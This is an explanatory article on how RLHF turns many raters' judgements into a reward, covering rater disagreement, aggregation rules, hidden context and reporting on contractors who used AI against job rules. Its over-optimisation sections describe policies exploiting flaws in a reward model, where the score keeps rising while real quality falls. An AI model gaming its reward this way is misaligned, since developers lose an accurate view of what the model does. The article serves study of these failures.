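# Training AI on the judgements of many people: how the reward is produced and how the whole system can fail

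## How many people's judgements become one reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's opinions of their output. Raters read a model's answers and record which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and gives each new answer a score, called the reward signal. The developer then adjusts the first model, called the policy, so that its answers score highly. Developers use RLHF for tasks that no program can grade, such as giving advice or writing a short story. By 2023 it had become the main way to fine-tune language models before release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

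The equations in that survey include only one human, H, whose desires fit a single reward function. Casper and colleagues warn that this framework departs from reality in several ways, and the number of humans is an obvious one. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) write in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers usually train the reward model on pooled preferences from many crowdworkers. They also regard the result as a target for optimisation, not an accurate picture of anyone's values.

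### One judgement, from the rater to the policy

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built for training reward models. When a user asks, for example, why some Python code runs slowly, two language models from a pool of 17 each write an answer. A rater with experience as a software engineer reads both, using written guidelines that, for code, cover whether the answer has enough comments and follows accepted style. The rater may search the web but may not consult a chatbot. The rater then scores the pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option to give zero, and justifies the score in a sentence or two. Two to four other people score the same pair independently.

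The next step is to review the ratings. The first HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, added manual reviews to the automated checks, and for the 2025 set Wang and colleagues also filtered out raters who performed badly. The developers then combine the raters' scores into one score for each pair. They remove any pair that even one rater marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, they keep the three scores closest together, discard the pair if those three differ by more than two points, and otherwise round their average to a whole number. This leaves 40,476 pairs. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, through two firms, Scale AI and Translated.

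Some developers do not average people's judgements before training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a system in which about 40 contractors ranked answers to prompts. Each ranking covered between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one person. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so their rankings often conflicted, and these conflicts remained in the training data. The judgements were combined when the reward model was trained, by fitting one set of scores to everybody's choices as closely as possible.

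The standard way to do that fitting is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B for the same prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if higher by 2, about 88%. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also divide the difference by a parameter β, which is larger when raters are noisier.

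Training starts with a reward model that gives more or less arbitrary numbers. For each comparison, the formula turns the model's two numbers into a probability for the choice the rater made. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the rewards so that answers written by their own contractors averaged 0.

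The formula gives the same result whether raters are unsure or disagree with each other. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference in reward between A and B is about 0.85, whether all 100 were unsure but leaned towards A, or 70 were certain of A and 30 were equally certain of B because they hold different values.

No rater takes part in the last step. The policy writes answers to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score that grew as the policy drifted from the model they had started with. The engineer's opinion of the Python answer affects this step only through the small change it made to the reward model's parameters.

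### Why developers hire many raters

The simplest reason to use many people is the number of judgements required. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and the dataset behind HelpSteer3 needed at least 120,000 separate scores. The returns diminish steeply, though. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable quality of the policy's answers followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Across their range, a 500-fold increase in data raises that term by only about 40%.

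Developers also need many raters because the work can require more expertise than any one person has. For HelpSteer3, the raters of science questions had to have a relevant degree, and others had to be fluent in one of 13 languages.

The statistical reason for combining several people's judgements is that independent mistakes cancel out. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78.4% of the time. With five such raters the figure is about 84%, and with enough of them the majority is almost never wrong.

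*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) contains a small test of whether real raters make independent errors. On comparisons that several people had labelled, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common label among three agreed 77% of the time. If the researchers were always right and the labellers' errors were independent, the second figure should have been 81%. The gap could mean that the labellers shared some of their mistakes, but most of it could come from the researchers' own errors. Ouyang and colleagues put the agreement between researchers in that project at 73%, which means that each was right about 84% of the time if their errors were independent too. Allowing for those errors lowers the prediction for three independent labellers to about 78%, so the test doesn't settle much.

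### When raters make the same mistake

There are better grounds for expecting shared mistakes. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF experiment, raters chose the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recounts that the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Carelessness may explain some of that gap. To the extent that the labellers understood the task differently from the researchers, hiring more of them under the same instructions would only have reproduced the misunderstanding more precisely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* addressed this problem with detailed onboarding, an open channel to the labellers and regular feedback.

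Guidelines can also cause the problem. InstructGPT tended to hedge, giving several possible answers to a simple question that had only one. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, which led raters to favour hedged answers and the reward model to score such answers highly. Pay can have a similar effect. Casper and colleagues point out that paying per example gives every rater the same incentive to cut corners.

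A short derivation shows how much such correlated errors cost. Let each of $n$ raters' scores have variance $v$ (the usual measure of spread) and let any two raters' errors have correlation $r$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is $v/n$. With correlation it is $v[1+(n-1)r]/n$, because each rater's error now overlaps with those of the $n-1$ others. Asking how many independent raters would give an equally steady average yields the effective number:

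$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula this way, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) does the same for yes-or-no votes. The effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, however large $n$ becomes.

| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
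| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.2, then, 100 raters count as about 4.8, and the next 900 add less than a fifth of a rater.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* points out that the effective number describes how steady an average is, while the accuracy of a majority depends on how the errors are shared. So 100 such raters don't necessarily vote as well as five independent ones. Suppose the 100 raters are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2. If they all copy a single opinion on a random fifth of questions and judge independently on the rest, their majority is right about 94% of the time. Suppose instead that each rater is right 87% of the time on three-fifths of the questions, but the rest contain a trap that only 45% of raters avoid. Individual accuracy and correlation are almost exactly the same as before, but the majority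 is right only about 66% of the time, which is worse than one rater alone, because the raters who miss the trap usually outvote those who notice it.

The clearest recent measurements concern AI judges, which developers increasingly use alongside or in place of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, taking the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) raised the panel to 32 models and still found only about two effective votes.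 When the goal was to reproduce the full spread of human opinion, the same panels were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people. These figures can't be assumed to hold for human raters, who, unlike the models, have not all learned from much the same text, but they show that a large panel does not guarantee many independent judgements.

### Failures that belong to no single rater

The simplest alternative is a single-rater design, in which one person judges each output as a whole and that judgement is the reward. No other ratings offset that person's mistakes and blind spots, but the design is a useful baseline because no intermediate steps separate the judgement from the reward.

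A system-level failure is a wrong reward that comes from the way a developer collects, divides, combines or uses judgements. It may not be visible in any one rater's work. Suppose five people score the two answers to the Python question. Three find the second answer clearer and give 2, 2 and 1. The other two run the code, see that the second answer crashes, and give −3 each. The HelpSteer3 rules keep only the three scores that are closest together. Their average rounds to 2, so the crashing answer enters the dataset as the better one. The rule is useful for removing careless scores, but here it removes the two correct ones. Wang and colleagues report no such case.

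The three raters who never ran the code made an ordinary mistake that any of them would have made working alone. The system failed when its filter treated the two careful raters as outliers. To tell the two kinds of error apart, one can ask whether the reward would still be wrong if one careful person, with enough time, had judged the whole answer and nobody had processed the verdict afterwards. If so, the cause is the limits of human judgement, and no change to the aggregation will fix it. InstructGPT's hedging fits this test less neatly. A lone rater with the same instructions would also have rewarded it, but the fault was in the instructions, which are part of how the developer collects judgements, so it counts as a system-level failure.

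In HelpSteer3, scores for general, science and coding questions cluster near −2 and 2, while scores for multilingual questions cluster near 0. Scale AI's raters supplied the first group of scores and Translated's raters supplied the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that one firm may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give more extreme scores, though easier prompts could also explain the pattern. If training was the cause, the pooled data make the differences between multilingual answers look smaller than they are, even though every rater used the scale consistently.

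### Over-optimisation

Even a few wrong rewards among 40,000 pairs can do harm once a model is trained on them, because training can lead to over-optimisation. This means training so hard on an imperfect reward that the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

Gao and colleagues measured it without human raters, whose labels would have cost too much. A large reward model played the part of the humans and supplied the "gold" score. Smaller reward models learned from 90,000 comparisons that the large one had labelled, and the researchers then optimised a policy against the small ones. One method, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As they pushed harder, the small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-n the gold score followed

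$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ), α sets the early gain, and β (unrelated to the noise symbol above) sets how fast the gain turns into a loss. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so withstood more pressure. A penalty on distance, like the one in InstructGPT, behaved much like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues thought that this result might depend on their settings.

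Training finds flaws that ordinary checking misses because it favours the answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model badly overrates some feature found in one answer in 10,000. A developer who inspects 100 random answers has a 1% chance of seeing one with that feature. Best-of-n with n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried, will almost certainly draw at least one and select it, because the overrating gives it the highest score. Reinforcement learning has the same effect gradually. Whenever the policy produces an overrated answer, the algorithm makes similar answers more likely, and soon they are no longer rare.

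Training also leads the policy to produce answers unlike those the raters compared. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example. If the longer answer was always better in the raters' comparisons, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and training will then produce answers longer than any the raters saw. Collecting new judgements on the updated policy's answers and retraining the reward model on them helps.

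*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. Aouad and colleagues argue that, for optimisation to remain safe, the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This relationship held a little less closely in one set of runs where they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

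That last result is reassuring only about noise, because the reversals were independent of each other and independent errors average out. Neither team tested errors that raters share, and Gao and colleagues say their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. A shared error is more dangerous because it reaches the reward model as a consistent pattern, which the policy can then learn to satisfy. Having the same raters evaluate the finished model won't reveal the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this "perilous", because training pushes the model to exploit the quirks of the labelling process and the same raters bring those quirks to the test.

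### Answers too long or too specialised for one reader

Raters also have to read more and know more. The conversations before the answers in HelpSteer3 averaged about 2,600 characters, against about 700 in the previous version of the dataset. Ouyang and colleagues could generally tell contractors to skip anything they weren't expert enough to judge, but a developer who wants a model to do specialist work can't skip it. Giving raters more time isn't enough. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people had as long as they liked to check summaries written by a model and still missed more than half of the critical errors. Long conversations also cost more to judge, so a fixed budget pays for fewer of them or for more hurried judgements.

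Here developers can no longer rely on a single careful rater, even as a standard of comparison. They can hire specialists, give raters AI assistance, or split the task into parts that different people can judge (decomposition). Each of these methods adds a step between what a person saw and the reward the policy receives.

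## When raters disagree: two standards merged in one preference dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes one of the best-known preference datasets, which Anthropic built from two tasks. In one task, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help or advice and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful answer. A developer can train one reward model on both sets by reversing the red-teaming choices, so that the less harmful answer counts as better. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, policies trained on both sets were significantly less harmful than policies trained on helpfulness alone.

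Merging the sets can give the reward model contradictory labels. Suppose a user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign. A rater judging helpfulness should choose the answer that lists the tools, and a rater judging harmlessness should choose the refusal. Each choice is correct under that rater's instructions, but the reward model doesn't receive the instructions that explain why the labels differ.

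### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context". The term covers anything that affects the raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the instruction a rater followed, a passing lapse of judgement, or the rater's identity, which disappears when a developer pools everyone's choices.

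They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on all users' pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This slightly benefits most users, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

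To measure the effect in real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One learned from helpfulness labels, one from harmlessness labels and one from both. The researchers tested them on 187 pairs of answers, one harmful and one safe, to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary requests, though, the harmlessness model picked the answer that raters had found more helpful only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 68.2% for the combined one.

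The 25.1% probably overstates the harm done by Anthropic's original data. The red-teaming prompts in those data mostly look harmful and the others don't, so a reward model can predict from the prompt which standard applies. The researchers found that their first models did this. To remove the clue, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. They also scored ready-made answers instead of training a policy, so the experiment measures a weakness in the reward, not its effect on a finished chatbot.

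The results date from 2023 and come from a small model, but researchers still use the dataset widely. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports training 54 reward models on the dataset's helpful, harmless and mixed parts to study the same conflict.

### How the fitting counts votes

If equal numbers of raters apply each standard, the direct comparison between the list of tools and the refusal is a tie, so their comparisons with other answers determine which gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough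 to give each answer any score.

The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each answer $a$ must add up to the wins that raters gave it:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The left side is larger for answers with higher rewards, so an answer with more total wins must have a higher reward, whichever rivals it beat.

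Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for a total of 1.4. C's total is 0.4. B therefore gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each alternative. B's fitted reward is about 0.31 above A's, so the model predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, when only 40% do.

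B has some claim to win, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. But C's effect on the result is hard to defend. Every rater thinks C is worse than B, yet A would have won by 60 to 40 without C in the dataset. The developer can therefore change the winner by choosing which answers to compare. Raters can also change it by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% group pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who want to influence the model have an incentive to do this.

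Disagreement can also leave the reward model with no preference among the answers. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each answer wins half its comparisons, so the fitted rewards are equal, as they would be if the raters had tossed coins and split evenly. No set of scores could reproduce all three majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. The policy learns nothing from these raters about which answer to give, and a few extra comparisons of one pair would be enough to make the rewards unequal.

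The Borda count can also be written as the average of an answer's percentiles under each rater or standard, which helps to explain the jailbreak results. Suppose the list of tools is at the 95th percentile for helpfulness and the 10th for harmlessness, while the refusal is at the 5th and the 90th. The list ranks higher, with an average of 52.5 against 47.5. Percentiles also limit how much a strong objection can count, since an answer can't rank lower than last, however dangerous it is. For the same reason, the poorer students' great need for information about grants counts for little against the mild annoyance of everyone else.

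A better algorithm can't always recover how much people care from comparisons alone. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. Answer B is better on average if it is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, but worse if it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Raters split evenly between A and B in both cases, so the data are identical. But Siththaranjan and colleagues find that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently, the fitted rewards rank the answers by their average worth.

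### Disagreement within one standard

Separating helpfulness from harmlessness would remove the conflict that Anthropic's two tasks created. Recent evidence suggests that much disagreement would remain, some of it between ratings that the same person gave at different times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human ratings. In one, a rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, called PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One of them gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, raters' two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

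Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters affect a group's verdict. They measured how much each rater's scores varied among requests on the same theme, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. The researchers then simulated groups of five raters, using a score of 50 to divide harmful from harmless, and report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

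It is unclear how the 18.6% was calculated. The paper's appendix lists 17 reversals when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. If the 18.6% combines the two, dropping inconsistent raters reverses the verdict on only about 11% of requests. That would still be a large effect, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Requests on one theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them may look inconsistent by this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

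Experts can disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers about mental health on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable reliability.

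The psychiatrists agreed least on whether the chatbot had made its limits clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5, and said in an interview that only answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI deserved a high score. A more lenient colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The lenient psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the strict one gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging these scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion.

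The damage from averaging depends on how the developer uses the scores. A psychiatrist who gives nearly every answer a 2 lowers all the averages by a similar amount and hardly changes their order, so a reward model trained on comparisons would learn this quality almost entirely from the other two psychiatrists. A safety filter with a fixed pass mark would be affected much more. Jafari and colleagues also found the most disagreement on answers about psychosis, suicide and self-harm, although the gap between suicide and attention-deficit disorder, the topic with the least disagreement, was only 0.14 points on the five-point scale. Because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, the study can't show how often they would have scored the same answer differently a second time.

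Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help, because the interviews revealed different clinical philosophies, not confusion about the task. That seems too pessimistic, at least for this quality. A developer could require every answer to state that it comes from an AI, and a psychiatrist could apply the rule without agreeing with it. Whether the developer should overrule the psychiatrist is a separate question.

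Raters can choose different answers without disagreeing, if several answers are acceptable and the format makes them pick one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. It could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 locally relevant prompts. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers each had approval from at least two people.

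That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and random acceptance at that rate would have given about 80% of prompts two or more answers with majority support. So the 79% shows mainly that people found most answers acceptable, and the case for distinct cultural viewpoints rests on the reasons participants wrote down. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, but one trained on such judgements could give two equally popular answers nearly equal rewards. The AI would then stop producing the lower-scoring answer only if the developer optimised hard for the top score.

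### What one rater would change

A single careful rater would avoid the merging problem. On the stop sign question, that person would weigh the list's usefulness against the harm and reach one verdict. If the rater's preferences are consistent, they can't form a cycle, and their Borda count reproduces the rater's ranking, so adding answer C could not change the order of A and B. The rater's own inconsistency would remain, and the scores for "Hello" suggest it can be considerable.

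A single rater's standards would, however, apply to every user. The strict and the lenient psychiatrist differed by 1.69 points in their average scores for making limits clear. Hiring only the lenient one would train a chatbot that seldom needs to mention that it is an AI, while hiring only the strict one would produce scores that barely distinguish most answers. A rater picked at random from the college chatbot's customers would probably be well off and find the Pell Grant information a nuisance. This bias would also be harder to notice than a disagreement between raters, because a dataset with one rater has no conflicting labels to prompt an investigation.

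### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy for Anthropic's data is to record which standard each rater applied, train a reward model for each standard, and combine the two scores openly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this works only if the developer knows which standard each rater used, and raters may read the same instructions differently without anyone noticing.

A proposed method, distributional preference learning, represents the disagreement in the reward model. For each answer, the model produces a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single number. One version uses a bell curve, and another assigns probabilities to ten fixed reward levels. Training adjusts the distributions so that a reward drawn at random from the preferred answer's distribution is likely to exceed one drawn from the other answer's. A wide distribution means that raters judged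 the answer differently, and more data won't necessarily make it narrower.

Predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer can reveal hidden context that nobody recorded. When the distribution was a bell curve, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in reward for the model trained on helpfulness labels, 77% for the one trained on harmlessness labels and only 53% for the one trained on both. To reduce the harm, the researchers scored each answer cautiously, using the 1st percentile of its distribution. The table gives results for models trained on both standards.

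| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring answers cautiously. Keeping the distribution did not help by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard model when the researchers used the average. A cautious score penalizes any answer that divides raters, whatever the reason. Information about Pell Grants divides the college chatbot's users, so a cautious score might make the chatbot even less likely to provide it.

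Jafari and colleagues would preserve the distribution more literally. They recommend that experts declare their clinical approach before rating, that developers store the scores by approach, and that people review the answers that experts disagree on most. This takes more expert time, and it doesn't settle which approach a general-purpose chatbot should use with the next user.

Another family of methods protects the worst-off group. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives priority during training to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst. If the college chatbot's developer recorded income, this could give poorer students' choices more weight. The developer must first decide which groups matter and find out who belongs to them. A small group's mistakes would gain influence along with its needs, and Siththaranjan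 and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Developers can also replace the Borda count with another rule from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. The Copeland rule counts how many rivals an answer beats by a majority and subtracts the number it loses to. It would choose A in the 60–40 example, because A beats both rivals, but would still give a tie for the three-way cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer can apply this rule to a model that predicts the share of raters preferring each answer in a pair, and can change the rule later without collecting or learning the preferences again. But scoring a new answer then requires comparing it with many others. The rule also treats a majority of 51% like one of 100%, so it would not help the students who need grants. Bridging, which Community Notes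 on the social network X uses, rewards approval from people who usually disagree.

None of these rules can fix a rating that never reflected an opinion. To catch such ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters some items twice, and estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Developers can also estimate statistically which raters are reliable. Repeated items won't reveal that two raters are using different meanings of "helpful" if each applies their own consistently.

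### What raters are for

Which remedy to choose depends on why a rater's opinion should count. Coyne distinguishes three possible reasons. Raters may extend the designer's judgement to cases the designer has no time to consider. They may give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, in which case their decision counts because of who they are, as a legislature's does.

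The InstructGPT paper fits the idea of extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they selected contractors partly for agreeing with them. On this view, a contractor who departs from the designer's wishes has made a mistake, which the designer may overrule. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them for agreement, which Coyne interprets as asking for evidence. His example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method from Gordon and colleagues. It predicts how each rater would label an item and lets the developer choose whose views decide the label, and in what proportions. Gordon and colleagues accepted that giving due weight to minority groups' labels lowers measured accuracy, on the grounds that no classifier can satisfy everyone.

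If the PluriHarms raters were giving evidence about which requests are dangerous, it could make sense to drop those who contradict themselves. If the raters had the authority to decide, dropping the inconsistent ones would take votes away from people who tend to be more permissive, and the verdicts would become stricter only because of who could vote. The meaning of the psychiatrists' dispute also depends on why they were consulted. A designer who wants raters to extend company policy can settle the dispute with a rule. One who wants evidence about safety has learned that the experts don't provide a clear answer. One who wants a legitimate decision has asked the wrong people, because three psychiatrists trained in the US can't speak for patients or the public.

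Coyne argues that hired raters could have authority over the company that employs them, even though it pays them, writes the questions and chooses the aggregation rule. Organisations can create bodies whose decisions bind them, as governments do with independent agencies. His conditions are demanding: the raters must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must in some way consent to be bound. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, who were screened for agreement with the researchers, fall far short of these conditions.

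Coyne also argues that extension and authority can't be combined. A developer that removes raters for disagreeing with it cannot then claim that the public decided. That claim would shift responsibility for the model's behaviour onto people who never had the power to shape it. Vague instructions cause a related problem. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but it was unclear whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own consciences. If contractors chose different standards, their choices added to the hidden context.

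He recommends separating the questions and settling each kind differently. Raters with relevant knowledge would give evidence on whether a medication dose is correct, the designer would choose the chatbot's tone by taste, and a representative group would decide whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. This needs more computing and several rating processes. It also leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do over the stop sign. Coyne says that the designer, the evidence or the public must settle that question too. With one reward model trained on merged data, the weighting depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the developer collected and which responses they happened to include.

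## Paid raters at scale: the contractor workforce behind ChatGPT

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that some of the contractors who train OpenAI's models had used AI to do the work, against the job's rules. Most remedies for disagreement assume that a rating records what a person thought of an answer, which may not be true when the rater used AI. A developer, a staffing firm, reviewers and raters share the work, and each can meet its own target while the reward gets worse.

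### What the reporting establishes

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), the first report, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* gives more detail from the leaked documents behind that report. A contractor summarises what the user was trying to do, critiques several versions of ChatGPT's reply and scores them from 1 to 7. OpenAI wants replies with fewer emojis and less flattery (which models can learn from users' ratings). It also doesn't want ChatGPT to claim human experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may say it found some information, but not that it knows what something feels like.

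*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a second report, appeared eight days later. Its evidence about the rules is good because it comes from internal documents. According to one document, projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Under another, reviewers, who are contractors hired to check other contractors, may not use AI, even for grammar or translation. They also may not use AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable. A reviewer who suspects that a rater used AI must not explain why, because the rater could then hide it better.

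How often contractors break the ban is much less certain. Cox spoke to three, all anonymous because their employers had not allowed them to talk to the press. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said colleagues use it "all the time", and that in a group of thousands "tons" had been caught. One also admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. These are three people's impressions, and contractors who have seen dismissals may be more willing to speak to a journalist.

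Two of the three worked for Mercor, an intermediary that hires experts to train AI. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. This supports the workers' account of the policy but gives no numbers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that OpenAI made no detailed public reply, and notes that the reporting doesn't prove any damage to OpenAI's models. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* notes that the Project Lily material does not identify the model that the ratings train.

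### From the developer to the rater

Asking each rater a narrower question is one way to collect many judgements. Project Lily's contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team grades it. If so, the reward for a charming reply with a subtle error depends on how OpenAI combines the teams' scores, and the reply could score higher than the alternatives even if both teams did their work perfectly. A single careful rater who judged the whole reply would have to decide how much the error mattered.

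A contractor also said the Project Lily guidelines change often and sometimes contradict each other. The version a rater followed is therefore another piece of hidden context.

Intermediaries such as Mercor earn money by delivering ratings that the client accepts. Gold reports for CNN in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* that Mercor pays its experts more than $1 million a day and that its annualised revenue grew from $1 million to over $500 million in less than two years. Because such a firm sells human expertise, it has a strong reason to remove raters whose AI use the client might notice. It has less reason to look for AI use that nobody can detect, because each removal loses it a trained worker and delays the project. This weakness in the incentives is not evidence that Mercor ignores AI use by its raters.

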